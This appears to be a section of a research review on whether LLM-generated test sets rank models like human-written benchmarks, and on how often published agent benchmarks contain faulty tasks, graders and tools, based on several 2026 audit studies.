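The figures for Maheshwari and colleagues combine results from all six generators, and the ranges cover different datasets and scoring rules. The last two correlations are calculated from Gill and colleagues' published scores.

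All three studies found cases where the scores changed a lot. On DROP, the generated questions raised every model's score by 17 to 24 points without changing the order. On one of Maheshwari and colleagues' sets, which contains requests for flight information, real and synthetic scores typically differed by about 24 points, yet the rank correlation was 0.94. Majurski and Matuszek found that questions written by GPT-4.1 mini were so easy that every model scored close to 100%. The models' ranking still correlated at 0.75 with their ranking on the human-made test, but the scores correlated at only 0.28.

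Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the low correlations for names to the difficulty of the task, because a model must find and classify several names in each text. That is plausible, but the scoring rule seems to matter just as much. On the same political texts, the correlation was 0.94 when they scored the types of name and 0.20 when they gave credit for partly matching names. The models also stayed in roughly the same order on DROP, which requires harder reasoning.

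The spread of the models' scores partly explains the contrast between DROP and CondaQA. On the human-written questions, scores spanned 24 points on DROP but only 11 on CondaQA. The CondaQA percentages are consistent with a set of 116 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about 4 points, so chance alone could change the order of several models. But Gill and colleagues also found a large change on a stricter measure, which requires a correct answer for all four versions of a passage. Llama 3.3 70B fell from first place, with 51.2%, to last, with 36.4%.

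Invalid questions are unlikely to be the cause. The test included a generated question only if one of the researchers had judged it valid and at least two of three annotators agreed on its answer. Gill and colleagues also asked 16 language researchers to choose between human and generated material, and these researchers often preferred the generated versions for following the instructions more closely. LLM judges likewise rated the science tasks in *AutoSciBench* above human-curated ones. Such ratings may justify trusting individual questions, but they don't establish that a test will rank models correctly.

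The correlation also depends heavily on which model generates the questions. In Majurski and Matuszek's multiple-choice tests, it ranged from 0.25 for questions by Llama 3.2 3B to 0.92 for questions by Llama 4 Maverick. Mixing questions from five generators gave 0.91, higher than nearly all of them individually. For open-ended questions, the same mixture reached only 0.61, while Gemma 3 27B alone reached 0.85. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend averaging over several generators because none of theirs was best on every task. Averaging reduces the effect of an unusually bad generator, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the generators share.

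For 11 of the 12 human-written question sets in Majurski and Matuszek's comparison, a model rewrote the questions to make sense without the passage and, where necessary, invented the wrong answer options. Using other models for the rewriting barely changed the results. Still, the model-written text in both tests may have made them more alike than a generated test and an unedited human one would be.

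### Whether models fail for the same reasons

The CondaQA results also allow a rough check of the models' weaknesses, because they include separate scores for three ways of editing a passage: paraphrasing the negation, changing what it applies to, and removing it. Every model scored highest on paraphrases in both tests, but for four of the five models the hardest kind of edit differed between the tests. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, did about equally badly on the other two kinds of edit in the human-written test, but in the generated test it scored 69.4% when the negation applied to something else and 55.8% when it was removed. These groups are small and some of the differences are only a point or two, so the check is suggestive at best.

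This comparison is harder for agents. Levi and Kadar report which company rules each model breaks on the generated tasks, but τ-bench's pass-or-fail scores don't include a matching breakdown. The failed runs on both tests would need to be classified in the same way, because two tests could rank models identically even if most failures on one came from misreading the policy and most failures on the other came from choosing the wrong tool.

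### Why a high correlation can mislead

Models of very different strength rank in the same order on almost any test. The table applies hypothetical score changes from a generated test (−4, +4, −3, +5 and −2 points) to five widely spaced models and five close competitors.

| Model | Spaced group, human-written | Spaced group, generated | Close group, human-written | Close group, generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
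| A | 80 | 76 | 62 | 58 |
| B | 65 | 69 | 60 | 64 |
| C | 50 | 47 | 58 | 55 |
| D | 35 | 40 | 56 | 61 |
| E | 20 | 18 | 54 | 52 |

The generated test is equally inaccurate for both groups. In the spaced group, the order doesn't change, so the rank correlation is 1. In the close group, B and D overtake A, and the correlation falls to 0.5.

A study can raise its correlation by adding weak models. If five much weaker models joined the close group, and both tests ranked them in the same order below it, the correlation would rise from 0.5 to 0.94, although A would still drop from first to third. This is a reason for caution about Majurski and Matuszek's 0.91, since their models ranged from 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. Wang and colleagues' correlations for SynAE have the same weakness.

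Human-written tests often leave the order of close competitors uncertain, so a generated test has no established order to reproduce. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks and found that for many neighbouring models, the probability that one was better than the other was close to 50%.

### What more test cases can fix

If the cases are independent and a model passes a share p of n cases, its score has a standard error of

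SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 cases and 1 point for 2,500. Generated tests have an advantage here because making 2,500 cases by hand would be very expensive. But the formula for the standard error assumes that each case provides new information, and cases made from the same template often don't, such as the τ²-bench tasks that share a call sequence.

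With m cases per template, the standard error becomes

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)r)),

where r is the correlation between results on cases from the same template. For 2,500 cases from 50 templates, with 50 cases each, the effect is large:

| Correlation within a template (r) | Equivalent number of independent cases | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,500 | 1.0 points |
| 0.1 | 424 | 2.4 points |
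| 0.3 | 159 | 4.0 points |
| 1 | 50 | 7.1 points |

At r = 0.3, increasing the total to 5,000 cases by doubling the number of cases per template lowers the standard error only from 4.0 to 3.9 points. Reaching the same total by doubling the number of templates lowers it to 2.8 points.

Adding templates doesn't help if they all share a fault. Suppose model A would pass 60% of properly graded cases and model B 57%, but the grader rejects a harmless date format that A often uses, which lowers A's score by 8 points to about 52%. With 100 independent cases, the standard error of the difference between the models is about 7 points, so a careful developer would see no clear winner. With 2,500 cases, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the developer would confidently choose B, the worse model.

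Hardy and colleagues measured a similar limit in real agent benchmarks. The shared factor in their study is the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. They define reliability as the share of the variation in models' average results that comes from lasting differences between the models. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking approaches

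σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA/n_a),

where σ²_M is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, σ²_MA is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and n_a is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, two scaffolds limit reliability to 0.67 and four limit it to 0.8, however many tasks there are.

In data from nine benchmarks, adding even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks helped much more, raising the estimated reliability of an overall ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. The study didn't cover templates, but the same reasoning suggests that a generated test should draw on several sources and graders before it adds more cases from any one of them.

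### What would justify replacing a human-written test

A convincing comparison would use models of similar strength and exclude any that wrote or filtered the tasks, since models can rank first on tests they write. It would report the overall correlation, how often the generated and human-written tests put closely matched models in the same order, and whether the same model comes first on both. It would estimate uncertainty by resampling whole templates instead of single cases.

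The human-written test also has to be large and accurate enough to serve as a standard. If two models each pass about half of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 10 points with one run per task, or less if they tend to solve the same tasks. For a 3-point difference to equal two standard errors, the test would need roughly 2,200 independent cases. Errors in the human-written test matter too, as the changed rankings after the BIRD corrections suggest. *SWE-ABS* (2026) kept the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but strengthened their tests, and the new ranking of 30 agents correlated at only 0.79 with the old one. If a generated test ranks models differently from a faulty human-written test, the generated test may be the better one.

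Random error limits how well any two tests can agree, so the correlation between generated and human-written tests needs a baseline. Researchers could split the human-written test into two random halves, compare their rankings, and then compare the generated test with each half, using the same number of independent cases. If the halves correlate at 0.7, a correlation of 0.7 with the generated test is as good as one could expect, but if they correlate at 0.95, random error does not explain the generated test's lower correlation. Repeating this with several scaffolds and simulated customers would show whether the agreement depends on one set-up.

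Passing this comparison would show only that a generated test ranks models in the same order as human-written tests. A company that requires a minimum success rate would still need to check the scores against real tasks, and a developer looking for weaknesses would need to compare the failed runs. The existing evidence is fairly encouraging for less demanding uses, such as eliminating clearly weak models before testing the rest on human-written tasks.

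## How many published agent test cases are faulty, and can automated audits find them?

A human-written test is a useful standard for a generated one only if its tasks and grader are sound. In 2026, several teams checked published benchmarks for faults, some by hand and some with language models. The error rates they report are hard to compare because some teams count faulty tasks and others count wrong verdicts on particular runs. For example, a task is faulty if its grader rejects one valid solution, but the grader can still give the right verdict on an agent that uses a different valid solution.

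### Auto Benchmark Audit

Wang and colleagues carried out the largest audit with Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), a tool they published in May 2026. ABA has two agents. The evidence collector downloads a benchmark's code and data and writes a program that puts every task into the same format. The auditor then opens the files for one task at a time and looks for faults in the instruction, the environment or the evaluation. It must cite a file as evidence for each fault and suggest a repair.

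In static mode, the auditor reads only the task's definition, including its tests and reference answer. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of agents' attempts, which can reveal faults that appear only when the software runs. Across eight benchmarks audited in both modes, the share of tasks flagged with major faults was on average 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode.

The severity scale rests on a thought experiment in which five experienced developers receive the instruction but not the tests:

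- **0, no issue:** Most of them would produce a solution that the tests accept. A clear task that is merely difficult also scores 0.
- **1, minor:** They could work out what the tests want, but only with deliberate effort, such as searching the project's history.
- **2, major:** No amount of expertise would make up for what is missing, or the tests check something other than the task.

One major finding concerns a task in Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The agent has to run Windows 3.11 in an emulator and allow external control of the keyboard. The test checks for the control connection only at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, a path that isn't in the instruction, so an agent that sets up a working connection at another path fails.

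The team ran static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, at about $0.60 per task. It flagged major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

| Field | Tasks audited | Major issue | Only minor issues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Agentic and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
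| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| All nine fields | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

These averages depend on the choice of benchmarks, which came from recent model releases and one conference, NeurIPS 2025. They also count a fault once for every task it affects. In the safety group, the audit flagged 338 of 343 tasks in BenchmarkCards, BenchRisk and PrefCleanBench. One shared fault in each benchmark, or a format that the auditor misread, is more likely than hundreds of separate mistakes. Without those three, the safety figure would still be above a third.

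### BenchGuard and COBA

BenchGuard, which Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, introduced in April, takes a simpler approach. It puts the instruction, reference solution, evaluation script and environment settings into a single prompt and asks a model to find contradictions between them. If one repair would remove two findings, the model should report them as one. BenchGuard sorts faults into 14 kinds:

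| Where the fault is | Kinds of fault |
| --- | --- |
| Reference solution | Wrong method; wrong data; wrong output format |
| Evaluation | Bias towards one solution; mismatch with the instruction; valid formats not covered; wrong tolerance; randomness ignored |
| Instruction | Missing information; contradiction; impossible request |
| Environment | Missing software; wrong file paths; insufficient resources |

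In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, the audit found 12 faults that the benchmark's developers confirmed. Nine subject experts had previously reviewed these tasks. In one task, the agent is instructed to analyse `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads a different file. In another, the agent must give drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the evaluation script searches for ordinary drug names.

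BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a more independent check. Experts had already revised 17 tasks in a set of 50, and Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 separate issues. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 exactly. Five models together identified 20, for $14.38 in fees. All five also flagged that one reference solution drops two samples without warning, an error the experts had missed.

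The five models produced 383 findings, counting duplicates, so someone still has to sort them. Of these, 272 matched none of the experts' revisions. Tu and colleagues reviewed those 272 in less than an hour and judged 24 to be strong candidates for real faults, which covered five distinct problems. Requiring at least three models to agree would leave less to read but find only 11 of the 24 known issues.

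COBA, from *AgentSuite* (2026), applies the same idea to tool-use tasks. It combines fixed rules with a language model's review to find mismatches between the user's request, the tools, the expected actions and the scoring. *AgentSuite* reports that COBA's findings closely match those of expert reviewers and that flawed tasks can change the results of model comparisons. BenchGuard, by contrast, excludes open-ended conversations and has not yet been tested on interactive tool use.

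### How many findings are right?

Recall is the share of known faults that an auditor finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are right. The table gives ABA's results with Claude Opus 4.6. A finding is a strict match if it identifies the same cause as the known fault, and a partial match if it identifies only the right area.

| Benchmark | Source of the known faults | Known faults | Recall, strict (with partial) | Precision, strict (with partial) |
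| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | The maintainers' own repairs | 21 | 67% (81%) | 58% (71%) |
| BixBench | Experts' revisions | 24 | 63% (79%) | 50% (71%) |
| ScienceAgentBench | BenchGuard's findings, confirmed by the authors | 12 | 83% (92%) | 41% (52%) |

Recall on ScienceAgentBench probably overstates recall on other benchmarks. BenchGuard originally found the listed faults, so the list omits any that this kind of tool can't detect. The BixBench list avoids that problem, but 21 of its 24 issues are details missing from the instructions, so it provides little evidence about wrong answers.

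The precision figures are probably too low. On Terminal-Bench 2, ABA made 24 findings about tasks that the maintainers had repaired, and 14 strictly matched a repair. The other ten count as wrong, even if some are real faults that the maintainers overlooked, so the resulting precision of 58% is a lower bound for those 24 findings. Precision across the whole benchmark could still be lower, because the maintainers had chosen these tasks for repair, and an auditor may raise more false alarms on sound tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore also reviewed 11 findings on seven tasks that the maintainers hadn't touched, and found that eight were right and one was partly right.

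The most relevant check on the large static audit is a human review of 56 major findings from 12 widely used benchmarks. Reviewers fully confirmed 73% of the findings and at least partly confirmed 91%. Applying the 73% rate to the agentic and tool-use tasks lowers the share of tasks with a major fault from 20.6% to about 15%. But ABA also misses faults, and if it finds only two thirds of them, as on Terminal-Bench 2, the share rises to about 23%. This estimate is rough because the two-thirds figure comes from trajectory mode on a single benchmark and a task can have several findings.

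Static mode may miss more than that. It flagged 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified as having major faults and 36 as having minor ones. OpenAI's engineers had found 82 faulty tasks in the same benchmark, so static mode rated at most about a quarter of those as having a major fault. ABA did flag the two tasks that OpenAI described in detail.

### Do higher scores mean better measurement?

Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by 9.6%, about as much as on SWE-bench Verified (9.9%). Wang and colleagues used the flags from trajectory mode for both. The recalculated scores of the 15 leading systems show how much of such a rise comes from minor flags:

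| Average rise among the top 15, in points | Without major flags | Without major and minor flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.9 | 11.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 6.4 | 10.7 |

On SWE-bench Verified, more than half of the rise comes from tasks with only minor flags. A competent developer could solve these tasks with some effort, so removing them may make the test easier without making it fairer.

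Removing any group of hard tasks raises scores. Judging from the published percentages, the wider filter appears to have removed about 100 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. The leading system had solved roughly a third of these and 91% of the rest. Removing 100 equally hard but fair tasks would have raised its score by the same amount, so the increase alone is not evidence that the removed tasks were faulty.

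Seeing agents fail could also have influenced the auditor, so Wang and colleagues compared its flags with the agents' results. Among tasks that agents had passed, trajectory mode flagged at least as many as static mode on most of the benchmarks. The flags therefore don't simply repeat the results, although failures could still have influenced some of them. There is better evidence for the major flags, since a human review found that 23 of 25 sampled from SWE-bench Verified in trajectory mode were right. The rise of about 5 points thus probably reflects mostly better measurement, but the additional 7 points are much harder to interpret.

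The changes in ranking are less informative. The top three systems on SWE-bench Verified stayed the same, while others moved by up to eight places under the wider filter. But after filtering, only about three solved tasks separate 4th place from 15th, so chance differences on a few tasks can reorder these systems.

### Repairing tasks instead of removing them

A stronger test is to repair the faults and grade the same agent again. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) did this for ELT-Bench, whose 100 tasks require agents to load data from several sources and transform them into new tables. They used SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and audited the 81 tasks in which it produced tables but at least one column was marked wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 investigated all 660 columns marked wrong in these tasks, and a data engineer checked its reports.

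| Cause of the mismatch | Columns | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent made a mistake | 442 | 67.0% |
| The grader rejected an equivalent result | 156 | 23.6% |
| The column's description was ambiguous | 32 | 4.8% |
| The reference values were wrong | 30 | 4.5% |

For example, the agent gave Aruba's growth rate as 0.0441, while the reference gave it as a percentage, 4.41. The instruction didn't say which format to use. Overall, 82.7% of the 81 tasks contained at least one benchmark error, but the agent had also made mistakes in most of those tasks. Only 12 tasks had benchmark errors and no agent errors.

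The team repaired the grader so that it accepted equivalent formats. For the 30 columns with wrong reference values, three engineers independently wrote new queries. Their results matched in only 58% of pairwise comparisons, so the team deleted these columns instead of choosing new answers. It kept the ambiguous descriptions, reasoning that agents should be able to handle them.

| Version | Correct tables out of 203 | Score |
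| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 46 | 22.7% |
| Wrong columns deleted | 50 | 24.6% |
| Grader repaired | 61 | 30.0% |
| Both changes | 66 | 32.5% |

Most of the gain therefore came from grading the existing columns correctly, not from deleting columns the agent had failed. Zanoli and colleagues had three engineers judge a sample without knowing the grader's verdicts. The engineers agreed with the new verdict on all 20 sampled columns where repairing the grader had changed it.

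This audit started from failures, so it could hardly lower the score. The engineers also checked 15 columns that both graders had accepted and found no errors, but a sample that small could easily miss an error rate of 10%. By contrast, Tu and colleagues note that corrections to ScienceAgentBench raised some scores and lowered others, depending on the model and its set-up.

### Wrong verdicts on agents' runs

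Another way to audit a benchmark is to read what agents did and compare the grader's verdict with an expert's. Vaghasiya and colleagues did this for 496 runs in July 2026. Three annotators reviewed the full records, which took about 11 minutes per run.

| Benchmark | Main grading method | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench retail | Final database and required statements | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
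| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Form of the calls and final state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| Total | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

Programs and LLM judges both made many errors. On BFCL, the program sometimes failed a run because of a difference in punctuation or in data unrelated to the request. Of the 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-bench, eight failed good work and three passed bad work. In one of the three, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without returning either. The run passed because the expected result was an unchanged database.

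Each rate comes from a single agent model, Kimi K2.6 on τ²-bench and MiniMax M2.7 on the other three benchmarks, and another model might run into a grader's faults more or less often. The labels may also be unreliable, since one of the examples from the "retail" part is about cancelling flights.

Vaghasiya and colleagues have a stake in the result because they present a rival benchmark, Tool-Veritas, in the same paper. Tool-Veritas uses programs to check facts and an LLM judge only for qualities such as clear communication. Its verdicts matched those of experts on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%). This supports the design, but the tasks and most of the agents were different, so it doesn't establish that Tool-Veritas grades better than the other four benchmarks would on the same work.

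*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. It found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong: the grader was at fault in 10.7% of the runs, and the task was broken in 4.7%. The audit covered only runs marked as failures, so 15.3% is not an overall error rate.

Some graders also work much worse on data they weren't designed for. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, compared BFCL's program for checking calls with one of their own. On 2,351 single-turn BFCL cases, BFCL's program rejected 67 calls that theirs accepted, and accepted 6 that theirs rejected. The difference was far larger on other datasets, as these accuracy figures for the same answers from GPT-5.3-chat show:

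| Dataset | With BFCL's checker | With the new checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BFCL, single-turn | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Hermes | 59.7% | 86.5% |
| xLAM-60K | 17.4% | 82.3% |
| ConFETTI | 0.0% | 53.2% |

BFCL's checker can mark a call wrong because a list is in a different order or because the model left out an argument whose default value was already right. The new checker may be too lenient in places, since it accepts longer texts that are only similar to the reference. Even so, a score of zero on ConFETTI clearly comes from the grader. A developer who converts a dataset and reuses a familiar grader could make the same mistake.

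### Scores that change between runs

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent through LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks 23 times. It passed between 55 and 73 tasks per run (57.9% to 76.8%), with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

If every task had an independent 69.4% chance of passing on each run, the standard deviation would be

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 4.7 points.

Scores vary between runs about as much as they would if no task had a stable result, though 23 runs are too few to measure this exactly. Consistently easy and hard tasks would make the variation smaller. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, so one run per model isn't enough to distinguish models that are a few points apart.

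Some of this variation comes from the agent and some from the grading. By default, the benchmark's software has GPT-4.1 mini write new criteria for each task and then judge the run against them, so the same work can be graded more strictly the next day. Grading one fixed set of runs repeatedly would separate the two sources, but Vaghasiya and colleagues did not do this.

Results are more stable when each test is a single tool call scored by a fixed grader. Agarwal and colleagues ran such tests 20 times and found that 78% to 90% of results, depending on the model, were the same in every run.

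### Faults inside the tools

Most of these audits assume the tools work correctly. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) instead compared what tools are supposed to do with what their code does. It examined 34 tools meant to change data, from four benchmarks, and confirmed faults in seven of the tools.

One fault is in the telecom part of τ²-bench. According to its description, the `refuel_data` tool can add data only to an active phone line, but the check for this is disabled in the code. In a trial, the tool added 40 GB to a suspended line and billed the customer $80.

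The fault matters for generated tests because many of them share the same code. In 1,135 of the 2,285 generated telecom tasks, the grader reads data that this tool can wrongly change. Those tasks are not necessarily faulty, since none of the reference solutions includes an attempt to refuel an inactive line. Nobody has measured how often agents attempt it.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether the benchmark would catch an agent that refuels a suspended line. They took the 1,120 reference solutions that use the refuel tool, suspended the line just before the refuel and reactivated it afterwards. The original benchmark passed all 1,120 runs, although the refuel broke the stated rule. After they repaired the tool, all 1,120 failed. ABA had found no major issue in the 114 telecom tasks it audited, and its published categories don't explicitly cover a tool whose code contradicts its description.

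MedAgentBench tests agents on simulated patient records, but its tool never changes a record. The tool reports that each change "executed successfully", and the grader relies on that message. This simplification is documented, but the agent doesn't know about it. Scores on tasks that require a change to a record therefore reflect whether the agent sent a suitable request, not whether it updated the record.

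### Generated, converted and human-written tasks

ABA's results cover several benchmarks of known origin, though Wang and colleagues don't group them that way. These are the static-mode results:

| Benchmark | How the tasks came about | Tasks audited | Major issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench telecom | A program combined hand-written parts | 114 | 0% |
| T1 | A model drafted templates, people edited them and a program filled them in | 200 | 27% |
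| SWE-bench Verified | A pipeline converted code changes and engineers reviewed the tasks | 500 | 4% |
| SWE-bench-Live | A pipeline converted code changes without such a review | 200 | 35% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | People wrote them | 89 | 6% |
| OSWorld-Verified | People wrote them | 369 | 16% |
| Toolathlon | People wrote or adapted them | 108 | 41% |

Error rates range from 0% to 35% in the generated and converted benchmarks and from 6% to 41% in the human-written ones, so origin alone doesn't predict how many cases are faulty. The benchmarks also differ in subject, complexity and grading, and an auditor that misses faults in tools will understate the error rates of some benchmarks more than others.

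The closest comparison is between the two SWE-bench versions, which use much the same conversion method. The gap between 4% and 35% is far too large to be chance and suggests that the engineers' review removed many bad tasks. The gap may overstate the benefit of that review, because static mode gave major flags to few of the faulty tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. The auditor could also be less likely to flag tasks whose solutions it has memorised.

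The other audits don't settle the question either. Vaghasiya and colleagues studied mostly human-written tasks, apart from BFCL's mixed collection, and measured wrong verdicts rather than faulty tasks. Experts also created or adapted the tasks in BixBench and ScienceAgentBench. A fairer comparison would apply one audit, with human checks, to the retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench, which share a grading system but differ in how their tasks were made. So far, Vaghasiya and colleagues have examined retail and ABA has examined telecom, using different methods.
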